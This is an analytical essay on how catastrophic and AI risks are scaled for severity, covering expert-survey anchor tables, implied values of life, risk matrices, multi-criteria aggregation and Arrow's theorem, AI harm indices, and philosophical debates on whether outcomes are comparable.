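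Overreliance on AI ranked 8th when the experts chose their top three concerns, but only 20th by mean severity. The two rankings come from different questions and partly different people, since everyone could name any risk as a concern. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the table may have missed part of what worried the experts. That seems likely here, because the table has no column for psychological harm and the study's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence on AI. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates reported incidents on a related table, has since added columns for psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. It still leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as job losses, because it rates one incident at a time.

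No column covered AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer, so experts were told to adapt the one for human rights, which many found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main figures and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the issue is unimportant. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that the risk would come to nothing, but thought that otherwise the suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. Even with a suitable column, this expert could only have recorded a tiny chance of level 5, the top of the scale, which is also the level of a $100 billion loss.

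### Implied exchange rates

An anchor table implies a price per death, even if nobody intended it to. If a level means "at least this severe", an outcome that only just reaches it through deaths alone is as severe as one that only just reaches it through financial loss alone. Dividing the financial loss by the number of deaths gives the implied price. At the top level of the Delphi table, that is $100 billion divided by one million deaths, or $100,000 per death.

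The same calculation works for any definition that joins people and money with "or". It gives $20 million per casualty for California's SB 53 and about $100 million for OpenAI's definition of severe harm, reading "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" as before. An older example is MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard for finding and reducing hazards in military equipment. Under its severity table, as reproduced in slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, a hazard is catastrophic if it could cause a death or a loss of more than $10 million.

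| Scale | Lower edge for people | Lower edge for money | Implied rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, level 3 | 1 casualty | $1 million | $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, level 4 | 100 casualties | $100 million | $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, level 5 | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| MIL-STD-882E, catastrophic | 1 death or permanent total disability | $10 million | $10 million |
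| California's SB 53 | 50 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 2,000 dead or gravely injured | $200 billion | $100 million |

The highest rate is a thousand times the lowest. Rounding to convenient numbers could explain a factor of three or so, but not a thousand.

The Delphi table is inconsistent, equating one casualty with $1 million at levels 3 and 4 but with $100,000 at level 5. As a result, a disaster that kills 500,000 people and costs nothing is "severe", while one that costs $150 billion and kills nobody is "catastrophic". At the rate used for levels 3 and 4, the 500,000 deaths would be equivalent to $500 billion, more than three times the cost of the "catastrophic" disaster.

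This is enough to reverse the order of two hypothetical outcomes, a pandemic that kills 10 million people and costs $2 trillion, and an infrastructure collapse that kills 100,000 and costs $10 trillion. The pandemic is worse at $1 million per death, with $12 trillion in total harm against $10.1 trillion, but the collapse is worse at $100,000 per death, with about $10 trillion against $3 trillion. The order changes at roughly $808,000 per death, which is between the table's two rates.

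Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold for catastrophic financial loss, the top level, at $10 billion, which would have implied a rate of $10,000 per death. They raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test with six experts, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. This change raised the implied value of a life tenfold, to $100,000, although nobody had changed their view of what a life is worth.

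The change also left a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". At least one expert, writing about discrimination, expected that it would be hard to keep losses below $20 billion a year with pragmatic mitigations. A $20 billion loss in one year falls in the gap, but five years of such losses total $100 billion, the lower edge of "catastrophic". Another expert asked what the harm should be measured against. If patients die because a biased kidney test kept them from getting transplants, should all of those deaths count, or only the ones that a realistic alternative to the test would have prevented?

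Legal thresholds may not imply an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, because they determine when someone has to act, such as by publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident. A legislator might choose 50 casualties with a chemical attack in mind and $1 billion with a cyberattack in mind, and never compare the two. The US military seems to set thresholds this way too. The Naval Safety Command puts an actual accident in its most serious class if it causes a death or at least $2.5 million in damage, a quarter of the figure in MIL-STD-882E, which covers possible accidents. Both scales belong to the same department, which is unlikely to value a sailor's life less in actual accidents than in possible ones.

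SB 53's figures therefore shouldn't be read as equating deaths with dollars. The same is largely true of OpenAI's definition, though OpenAI also uses its figures to define "severe harm". This objection is much weaker for the Delphi table, which triggers no duties. Its rows are meant to show experts which harms are equally severe, and the mean scores have no clear meaning unless those harms are. Saeri and colleagues accept this, and say that fixing the anchors would need a separate Delphi study. They also say that authoritarian lock-in may belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. If so, the top level's ratio of deaths to dollars makes it as bad as a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the minimum loss for that level.

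A more basic reply is that the calculation assumes any two outcomes can be compared in severity. If some can't be, two outcomes can both be bad enough for the top level without being equally bad, and the division gives a meaningless number. This reply avoids the exchange rates, but it requires giving up the claim that everything in a row is equally severe.

### How older scales combine the columns

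After rating each kind of harm, an assessor has to combine the ratings into one. MIL-STD-882E defines each severity category by "one or more of the following" outcomes, so the most severe harm determines a hazard's category. A hazard that could cause a single death is catastrophic, whether or not it would also destroy a building. The standard then pairs the severity category with a probability level. Projects must use its definitions unless the department formally approves different ones.

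The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs, has seven levels and three criteria: harm to people and the environment, loss of control over radiation inside a plant, and damage to "defence in depth", the layers of protection that prevent accidents. An event gets the highest level it reaches on any criterion. According to the IAEA's *The International Nuclear Event Scale*, the third criterion covers events that harmed nobody but in which the protections didn't work as intended. This criterion can raise an event only to level 3, so a near miss can't reach the levels kept for actual accidents, however close the plant came to disaster. In the Delphi table, by contrast, every column goes up to "catastrophic".

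INES distinguishes less well between events at the top of its scale. Wikipedia's *International Nuclear Event Scale* describes criticism of the scale for putting both Chernobyl and Fukushima at level 7, although Fukushima released about a tenth as much radioactive material and did far less harm. This matters less for INES than it would for a tool that sets priorities. According to IAEA slides, its main purpose is to tell the public promptly how serious an event is, and it doesn't replace national reporting rules.

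The UK's register is closer to what a register of AI catastrophes would need, because it compares pandemics, floods, wars and power cuts. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal security assessment. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk, then score its impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, officials score each dimension from 0 to 5 and combine the seven scores into one, but the document gives no formula for combining them. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the overall impact as driven by the most severe consequences, which suggests a method close to taking the highest of the seven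 scores.

A single dimension of harm can change a risk's overall impact score. In the 2026 edition, the government raised the failure of water infrastructure to the top score after finding that the effects on essential services would be much worse than it had thought. Water failure is now in the same cell of the register's matrix as a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, one that does damage gradually over many years, and assesses such risks by a separate method, so AI isn't in the matrix as a risk of its own.

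Rating a disaster by its worst column avoids having to add deaths to dollars, but it ignores the harm in every other column. A disaster could kill 900,000 people, cost $9 billion, cut off a whole country's power and end in an authoritarian takeover. On the Delphi table, it would be "severe" in four columns and therefore "severe" overall, while a financial crash that costs $100 billion and does no other harm would be "catastrophic". To avoid this, a scale has to add harms across columns, which requires a weight for each column.

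### Cox's results on risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, often green, yellow or red. Organisations use these grids for terrorism, road building, climate change and much else. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox noted that few researchers had tested whether the grids improve decisions. He compared the ratings with quantitative risk, meaning probability times severity, and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

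The last problem is easy to produce. Suppose a matrix combines the UK's likelihood bands with the death tolls in the Delphi table:

- Risk A has a 6% chance of killing 110 people. That puts it in the 5–25% band for likelihood and at level 4 for severity.
- Risk B has a 4% chance of killing 900,000 people. That puts it in the 1–5% band, one lower, and also at level 4.

A and B have the same severity level and A is more likely, so any sensible matrix rates A at least as high as B, and many would rate it higher. But A's expected death toll is 6.6 and B's is 36,000. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix from an earlier version of the US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

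Cox also worked out what a risk matrix must look like to avoid the worst errors. At minimum, every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green one, as *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains.

First, a red cell can't share an edge with a green cell. Suppose two such cells cover the same range of severity and the red one covers higher likelihoods. A green risk just below the edge, at the top of the severity range, would then be larger than a red risk just above the edge, at the bottom of the severity range.

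Second, if the lowest likelihood band starts at zero, none of its cells can be red. However severe the outcome, each cell includes risks so unlikely that they are smaller than some risk in a green cell. So if extinction is in this band, a consistent matrix can't give it the top rating unless its designers treat extinction as infinitely bad or stop measuring risk as probability times severity.

Risk matrices do especially badly when the more severe hazards are less likely, which is how many people think of AI catastrophes. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each at 0.5. A hazard below 0.5 on both is rated low, and a hazard above 0.5 on only one is rated medium. If each hazard's likelihood is 0.75 minus its severity, a hazard with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.1 is rated medium, although its risk (likelihood multiplied by severity) is only 0.065. A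 hazard with 0.375 on both is rated low, but its risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example is a smaller risk than every low one, so choosing priorities at random would work better than using the matrix.

Practitioners still have reasons to use matrices. Talbot (2018) argues that they keep a workshop on track, make priorities more consistent and present complicated information concisely, and that they mislead mainly when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. These benefits are plausible, but bad judgement doesn't explain the errors in the examples above, because every likelihood and severity in them is exactly right.

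Narrower bands reduce the errors. The UK register uses logarithmic scales, with each likelihood band about five times as high as the one before, so two risks in the same middle band can differ in likelihood by a factor of about five at most. Level 4 of the Delphi table, by contrast, covers 100 to a million casualties, a factor of 10,000. But the UK's scores are still easy to misuse, for example by averaging them. For some sensitive risks, the 2023 register published only the average score of a group. If one risk has a likelihood of 0.5% (a score of 2) and another has a likelihood of 12% (a score of 4), their average score is 3, which stands for 1–5%. Their average likelihood is actually 6.25%, which would score 4.

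Saeri and colleagues avoided part of the problem by asking experts for a probability at every severity level, so no expert had to assign a risk to one cell. The chart on MIT's results page reintroduces some of it by plotting each risk's expected severity against its likelihood of significant harm. Expected severity already includes likelihood, so a likely but moderate harm has its likelihood counted twice.

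## Combining several dimensions of harm into one score

A scale that counts harm on every dimension, not just the worst one, needs a list of dimensions, such as deaths and economic loss, and a rule for combining the results into a single ranking.

### Which dimensions to include

Nick Bostrom's grid is an early and influential scheme. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, describes the magnitude of a risk by its scope (how many people are at risk), its intensity (how badly each of them would be affected) and its probability. Leaving probability aside, three levels of scope and two of intensity make six cells, each with an example:

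| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) uses a larger grid. It adds two levels of scope, one for harms that affect many generations and one for harms that affect all or almost all future generations. Intensity now has three levels: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. (Bostrom calls intensity "severity", a narrower use of the word than "how bad the outcome is overall".) Existential risks occupy the most extreme cell.

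Extinction and mass suffering both belong in that cell. So does the permanent dictatorship, if it covers the world and drastically reduces people's quality of life. The pandemic and the infrastructure collapse are global but endurable, because humanity recovers. However, the pandemic is not endurable for the ten million people who die. Bostrom notes the same complication about a ten-year Nazi-style Reich, which humanity could survive but a persecuted ethnic group might not. An outcome's place on the grid therefore depends on whose fate the assessor considers.

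Grey and Segerie rate severity by the number of people affected and whether recovery is possible. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population. The pandemic kills about 0.1%, so it counts as catastrophic only if "affected" includes people who fall ill or lose their income.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) profiles six risks on seven dimensions that describe how a risk arises rather than how severe it is. The dimensions include whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI system causes it by succeeding or by failing, and whether it comes from one agent or several. Sudden loss of control, which ends in human extinction in Chin's example, matches a cyberattack on five of the seven dimensions. Chin uses the profiles to choose safeguards, such as identity checks on customers when the danger is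 deliberate misuse, and does not rate how severe any of the risks are.

Chin also collects dimensions of harm from other documents. A list from the OECD includes geographic scale, reversibility, recurrence and timeframe. A draft of the EU's code of practice adds speed and whether one harm tends to set off others. Chin's own list of harms includes loss of autonomy, which is similar to the loss of freedom that makes the dictatorship bad.

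### How much dominance can rank

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as bad on every dimension and worse on at least one. Comparing outcomes this way requires no weights, but it ranks only three of the ten pairs of test outcomes. In those three, extinction is worse than the pandemic, the infrastructure collapse and the dictatorship.

Bostrom's grid has the same gaps. For a fixed probability, risks become more serious as their scope and intensity increase. Genocide therefore ranks above a fatal car crash, but the grid doesn't rank genocide against the thinning of the ozone layer, which affects more people less badly. The 15 cells of the larger grid form 105 pairs, and 30 of these are unranked because one cell has greater scope and the other has greater intensity.

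Dominance usually ranks fewer pairs of outcomes as dimensions are added. If the dimensions were unrelated to each other, it would rank a quarter of all pairs on three dimensions, but only one pair in 64 on seven, the number in the UK's risk register. Real harms tend to occur together, so the true share is higher. Still, adding even one dimension can stop dominance from ranking two outcomes it ranked before. If loss of freedom were added, for example, the dictatorship might be worse than extinction on that dimension, because extinction leaves nobody alive to be unfree. Dominance would then no longer rank the two.

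### Weighted sums

A weighted sum ranks every pair. Each dimension gets a weight, and the score adds up the results:

severity = *a* × deaths (millions) + *b* × economic loss ($ trillions) + *c* × recovery time (years)

The dictatorship never ends, so the assessor has to make up a finite recovery time for it. An infinite recovery time would make its score infinite, however small the weight on time. The middle column of this table shows the scores if the assessor counts "never" as 100 years and sets all three weights to 1. The right-hand column shows the scores if the assessor then measures money in units of $100 billion and keeps the same weights.

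| Outcome | Loss in $ trillions | Loss in units of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 22 | 40 |
| Infrastructure collapse | 12 | 102 |
| Permanent dictatorship | 105 | 150 |

The pandemic is worse than the collapse in one column and better in the other, although only the unit differs. To keep the ranking, the assessor would have to divide *b* by ten along with the unit.

A weight is therefore an exchange rate, and "equal weights" has no meaning until someone states the units. In the middle column, a million deaths count as much as $1 trillion or one year of recovery, which works out to $1 million per death. The anchor table in the survey by Saeri and colleagues implies this rate, among others.

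Some analysts try to remove units by rescaling each dimension from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst result on the list. The effect of each weight then depends on which outcomes are on the list. If the pandemic is the deadliest outcome, the weight for deaths covers a range of ten million deaths. If extinction is added, the same weight covers about eight billion, so each death counts 1/800 as much. Nobody can say how important deaths are compared with money without knowing how many deaths and how much money.

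The dimensions can also overlap. People who die stop working, so a measure of economic loss already includes some of the effect of the deaths, and adding the two together would count that part twice.

If "never" still counts as 100 years, we can rank the pandemic, the collapse and the dictatorship in any of the six possible orders by choosing suitable positive weights. The table of outcomes alone gives no reason to prefer one order over another.

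The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described a similar problem in how scientists choose between theories. According to Okasha's *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011), Kuhn thought two scientists could agree that accuracy and simplicity matter, weight them differently, and choose different theories without either being irrational. On this view, there are many acceptable rules and no neutral way to pick one. Kuhn also saw that criteria can be ambiguous. Okasha replies that an ambiguous criterion can always be split into clearer ones, but then there are more weights to choose. "Reversibility", for example, could mean how long recovery takes, how much it costs, or whether it is possible.

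### When harms do not simply add up

Agreeing on how to weight the dimensions of harm is not enough to justify adding them into one score. When there are three or more dimensions, the way a person trades off any two must also not depend on the levels of the others. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa call this condition preferential independence in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

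Economic loss and recovery can easily violate it. Suppose outcome X kills 3 million people and costs $1 trillion, while outcome Y kills 1 million and costs $4 trillion.

- If society recovers from either outcome within two years, someone might judge X worse, because the economy grows back and the dead do not return.
- If society never recovers, the same person might judge Y worse, because every later generation is poorer and has less food and medicine.

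Each judgement is reasonable, but no weighted sum can reproduce both. The score of X minus the score of Y is 2*a* − 3*b*. Recovery time is the same for X and Y, so it cancels out, and the sum ranks them the same way with or without recovery.

One way to fix this is to measure economic loss over all future years, so that a permanent loss scores much higher than a temporary one. This counts duration twice unless the separate weight on duration is reduced. The other way is to add a term that multiplies loss by duration. Keeney and Raiffa describe formulas of this kind. With three dimensions, they can need seven weights instead of three, and someone has to judge what each weight should be.

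Scope and intensity should be multiplied rather than added. A harm that nobody notices isn't serious even if it reaches billions of people, but a weighted sum would give it a high score for scope alone. Bostrom avoids this by assuming that the value of lives is aggregative, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also says that nothing counts as a loss without a standard of evaluation, and that he has chosen a simplified version of one class of moral theories. The grid doesn't supply that standard by itself.

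Probabilities bring in a stricter condition. Consider two gambles:

- An even chance of ten million deaths together with a $10 trillion loss, or of no harm at all.
- An even chance of ten million deaths with no economic loss, or of a $10 trillion loss with no deaths.

Each gamble has a 50% chance of the deaths and a 50% chance of the loss, so the expected value of an additive score is the same for both. But a government might much prefer the gamble in which the two harms never happen together, because a country in economic ruin would struggle to cope with ten million deaths. If so, an additive score ranks the gambles incorrectly, even if it correctly ranks all outcomes that are certain to occur.

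### A vote among the dimensions

A majority vote needs neither weights nor units. It is the rule of counting columns, under which the pandemic, the collapse and the dictatorship form a circle. The circle comes from these three rankings:

| Position | By deaths | By economic loss | By duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | Pandemic | Collapse | Dictatorship |
| Middle | Collapse | Dictatorship | Pandemic |
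| Mildest | Dictatorship | Pandemic | Collapse |

Each outcome beats the next by two votes to one, and the dictatorship beats the pandemic by the same margin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) uses this pattern, with three voters in place of the dimensions, to explain the paradox of voting that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. Each voter ranks the options consistently, but combining their votes produces an inconsistent ranking.

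Adding a fourth dimension does not necessarily produce a consistent ranking. Suppose the dictatorship is worst for loss of freedom. It then beats the pandemic by three to one and ties with the collapse. If the pandemic is worse than the collapse for freedom, the pandemic beats the collapse, so the dictatorship should too, but it only ties. If the collapse is worse than the pandemic for freedom, the collapse ties with both the pandemic and the dictatorship, even though the dictatorship beats the pandemic.

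### Arrow's theorem for criteria

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes far beyond majority voting. His theorem is about combining people's preferences, but criteria can take the place of people. Arrow himself later worked on decisions with several criteria, in a 1986 book with Hervé Raynaud. Okasha treats each criterion for a good scientific theory as a voter with its own ranking, which makes the two problems formally identical. For severity, the voters are the dimensions of harm, and the conditions are as follows:

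- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result whatever order each dimension puts the outcomes in.
- **Ordering.** The result is always complete and transitive. Majority voting fails here because of the circle, and dominance fails because it leaves gaps.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every dimension ranks A as worse than B, then A is worse than B overall.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single dimension decides every comparison in which it has a strict view. A rule that always puts the outcome with more deaths on top fails this condition.
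- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The comparison between A and B depends only on how the dimensions rank A against B, and not on any third outcome.

If there are at least three outcomes, no rule meets all five conditions. Kuhn thought the problem was too many acceptable rules, whereas Okasha argues that there may be none.

A risk register can easily violate the last condition. Suppose an outcome gets one point on each dimension for every other outcome that is milder on that dimension. The pandemic, the collapse and the dictatorship then have three points each. Now add a famine that kills 5 million people, costs $1 trillion and takes eight years to recover from. The pandemic rises to six points, the dictatorship to five and the collapse to four. The three outcomes are no longer tied, although nothing about them has changed. The famine is milder than the pandemic on every dimension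 and should not affect how the pandemic compares with the dictatorship.

Arrow's conditions may not all suit criteria as well as they suit voters. Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, accepts that no rule for choosing theories can meet the conditions, and asks by what standard to judge the conditions themselves. The question is worth asking about non-dictatorship, because in an election that condition protects citizens from being ignored, and economic losses have no such right to protection. The better argument against letting deaths decide everything is that one additional death would then outweigh any amount of economic ruin, which few people believe.

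Unrestricted domain is also less obvious for criteria than for voters. Voters can change their minds, but the number of people an outcome kills is a matter of fact, so some combinations of rankings may be impossible. Okasha replies to criticisms of his analogy by Michael Morreau and Jacob Stegenga in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*. Estimates of severity are so uncertain that a rule that can handle only one set of rankings would be of little use. If the collapse might kill 100,000 people or 20 million, the rule has to work in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar reason, that analysts need to test how errors in the inputs affect the result. Excluding impossible combinations wouldn't save majority voting, because the test outcomes themselves give the combination that produces the circle.

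Dominance meets every condition except the remaining one, ordering, so the theorem is no obstacle for someone who accepts a partial ordering.

### Making the dimensions comparable

The usual way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use more information than rankings alone. Arrow allowed only rankings because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of one person's preference with another's. The economist Amartya Sen extended the framework to include how much each person gains or loses, and to allow comparisons between people. Okasha argues that the same approach works for choosing between theories if the criteria provide more than rankings.

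Combining several dimensions of harm into one severity score requires making them comparable. To use a weighted sum, we have to decide how large a financial loss is as bad as a given number of deaths. Rating an outcome by its worst dimension requires only that the levels be comparable, so that a 4 for deaths is as bad as a 4 for financial loss. An anchor table, which describes what each level means in each dimension, is an attempt to supply such levels.

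Shared grades can be enough, even without equal steps between them. Suppose assessors grade the three outcomes from 1 to 5 on each dimension, and the overall score is the middle of the three grades:

| Outcome | Deaths | Economic loss | Duration | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Infrastructure collapse | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Permanent dictatorship | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

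The grades preserve the three rankings that led to the circle, but combining the grades does not produce a circle. The dictatorship is the worst, and the other two tie. Adding a famine would not change how these three compare, because each outcome keeps its own grades. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) examines this kind of grading as a way to choose between scientific theories.

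However, this escape is only as reliable as the comparison between dimensions. If the assessors raise the pandemic's grade for economic loss from 3 to 4, its middle grade also rises to 4, even though the order of the outcomes on every dimension can stay the same (provided the dictatorship's grade rises to 5 and ties are acceptable).

A simpler change is to grade a ten-year recovery as 4 instead of 3. This leaves all three rankings unchanged, but the pandemic now ties with the dictatorship. The result depends on whether a 4 for duration is as bad as a 4 for deaths, and some philosophers doubt that such questions always have an answer.

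### Two recent methods that start from order alone

Vei and colleagues propose a measure called AIH, which needs only a ranking by severity. They apply it to 816 expert annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation records a kind of harm and the group that suffered it. The measure assumes this order of nine groups, from least to most severe: artists and content creators, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government, and the general public.

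For each kind of harm, the method goes up this list and plots the cumulative share of annotations against the position reached, divided by nine. AIH is the area under this curve, which equals the average position minus one half, divided by nine. A kind of harm therefore scores high if it mostly affects groups near the top of the list. The method starts with an order but averages the ranks, so it treats the steps between groups as equal.

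The order also ranks harms by who is hurt, regardless of how badly. A minor harm to the general public is at position 9, while an accident that kills a worker is at position 5. Vei and colleagues call their order illustrative and let users replace it.

Political and economic harms have the highest score, 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73. Financial and business harms have the lowest, 0.51. Vei and colleagues also calculated the lowest and highest scores each category could receive under every possible order of the groups. Political and economic harms range from 0.13 to 0.86, and financial and business harms from 0.35 to 0.67. Under the order that gives political and economic harms 0.13, financial and business harms score at least 0.35 and therefore rank above them.

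Vei and colleagues nevertheless describe the ranking as robust, because it hardly changed when they swapped neighbouring groups at random up to five times. This shows that small disagreements about the order of the groups matter little. But someone could disagree much more, for instance by putting the general public near the bottom because harms to the public are often small for each person.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses 1,498 incidents from MIT's AI Incident Tracker and takes the tracker's 0-to-5 severity ratings as given. The tracker rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm within each kind.

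For each kind of harm, Giudici and colleagues count the incidents at each severity level from 1 to 5. This gives a table with five rows, one per level, and three columns for direct, indirect and inferred harm. A Lorenz curve shows what share of all income goes to the poorest part of a population, and a Lorenz zonoid extends this to several columns. The zonoid is the smallest solid shape around a set of points, one for every possible selection of rows. Each point gives the share of each column's total that the selection contains. Giudici and colleagues then calculate multi-column versions of the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. One version, the distance-Gini, is based on how far apart the rows are.

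They also calculate AIH on the same data, this time using the severity ratings instead of an order of groups. The two measures give nearly opposite rankings, as four of the ten kinds of harm show:

| Kind of harm | AIH, direct harm | Distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.370 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |

Environmental harm has the highest distance-Gini because almost every incident has the same environmental rating, which is 1. If all incidents had the same rating, the index would be 0.462 whether that rating was 1 or 5, because the calculation ignores the order of the rows. Giudici and colleagues warn that higher values do not necessarily mean greater severity, but they suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination when setting priorities. Their data give little reason to examine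 environmental harm more closely.

AIH does respond to how high the ratings are. But its ranking of malicious content above physical harm relies on the assumption that a 3 for one is as bad as a 3 for the other, and ordering harms within each dimension can't establish that.

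## Outcomes that may be incomparable

To put the permanent dictatorship and the pandemic on one scale, an assessor has to know how many pandemic deaths would be exactly as bad as the dictatorship. Philosophers have four explanations of why such a number is hard to find:

- Ignorance: there is an exact number, but nobody knows it.
- Vagueness: the word "worse" isn't precise enough to pick out one number. Any number within some range would do, just as several different hair counts would do as the cut-off for "bald".
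- Parity: no number makes the two exactly equal. Over a range of death tolls they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.
- Incomparability: no number makes them equal, and over a range of death tolls none of these four relations holds.

### The small-improvement argument

The small-improvement argument is the main reason to think that two things can be unequal although neither is better. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2025) describes, is a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, uses a similar pair of careers and raises the lawyer's salary by $1,000. The argument has three premises:

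1. Neither the legal career nor the musical career is better.
2. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is not better than the musical career.

If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The better-paid legal career would then be better than the musical career, which contradicts premise 3. So neither original career is better than the other, and they aren't equally good.

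Suppose that neither the pandemic nor the dictatorship is worse, and that doctors then save 1,000 of the pandemic's ten million victims. If the two outcomes had been equally bad, the pandemic would now be less bad than the dictatorship. But someone who could not rank them before is unlikely to think that 0.01% fewer deaths makes the pandemic less bad. So the two outcomes were not equally bad.

It is hard to deny that the pandemic with 1,000 fewer deaths is better than the original, since nothing else changes. The argument also assumes that anything better than one of two equally bad outcomes is better than the other. This is true if "equally bad" means exactly equal. Derek Parfit and James Griffin thought that some things are only roughly equal, so that something can be better than one without being better than the other, but such things are not exactly equal.

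The claims that compare the pandemic with the dictatorship are more doubtful, because one outcome may be worse even though we can't tell which. Chang first replies to this objection with a case where ignorance seems impossible. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. She can judge with authority which drink tastes better to her.

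Nobody has that kind of authority about severity. Chang's second case is closer to judging severity. In it, an appointments committee studies everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither is more talented. The members have positive evidence for this conclusion, so anyone who thinks they are mistaken has to explain why careful people so often make the same mistake.

Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for our difficulty in ranking catastrophes than for our difficulty in ranking job candidates, because nobody has comparable evidence about a dictatorship that never ends. But it may not be the whole explanation, since we could specify every detail of life under the dictatorship and still not know how to rank it against ten million deaths.

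Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on judging a particular pair. Adapted to severity, the starting assumption is that two extra deaths can't turn a pandemic that is milder than the dictatorship into one that is worse. If some death toll made the pandemic exactly as bad as the dictatorship, one death fewer would make it milder and one more would make it worse. These two pandemics differ by only two deaths, which contradicts the assumption. However, someone who believes there is such an exact number will reject the assumption.

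Some philosophers think that natural language leaves no room for incomparable outcomes, a view for which the encyclopedia cites 2023 work by Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl. One argument is that, for any comparative, logic requires that x is at least as F as y or that y is at least as F as x. The severity ordering would then be complete, but the argument wouldn't help anyone work out which of two outcomes is more severe.

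A different objection is that the premises may be neither true nor false. Espinoza (2008) points out in *The small improvement argument* that the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in "better than". We may be entitled to say only that neither outcome is *definitely* worse.

### Broome's case for vagueness

On a common theory of vagueness, a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, called sharpenings, and a sentence is definitely true if it is true on all of them. One sharpening of "worse" might equate the dictatorship with 2 million pandemic deaths and another with 80 million. A pandemic that kills 10 million is worse than the dictatorship on the first sharpening and less bad on the second, so neither outcome is definitely worse. Saving 1,000 people from the pandemic would not change either comparison. But it is definitely true that either one outcome is worse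 or they are equally bad, because this is true on every sharpening.

John Broome argued in the 1990s that vagueness rules out incomparability. Suppose the dictatorship is incomparable with any pandemic that kills between 1 million and 100 million people. The edges of this range are surely vague. At 105 million deaths, say, the dictatorship is definitely not worse than the pandemic, but it is unclear whether the pandemic is worse.

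Broome's collapsing principle applies to lopsided cases like this one. If X is definitely not worse than Y, then Y is definitely worse than X unless Y is definitely not worse. So the pandemic with 105 million deaths is definitely worse, and the case is not unclear. The same reasoning removes every other unclear case, so the range would have perfectly sharp edges. Because that is hard to believe, Broome concluded that there is no such range.

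The principle has counterexamples. Luke Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* (2014), imagines a traveller who prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, while France might be better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, and therefore definitely large. But the same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, denies that the principle leads to this contradiction but still finds the principle implausible.

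Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions. In a chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), edited by Andersson and Herlitz, he gives a new argument based on Sartre's story of a student in occupied France who must either look after his mother or leave to join the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student can leave by a fairly safe route on the first day, but stays. On the second day he leaves by a dangerous route, the only one still open, when he could have taken the safer one the day before.

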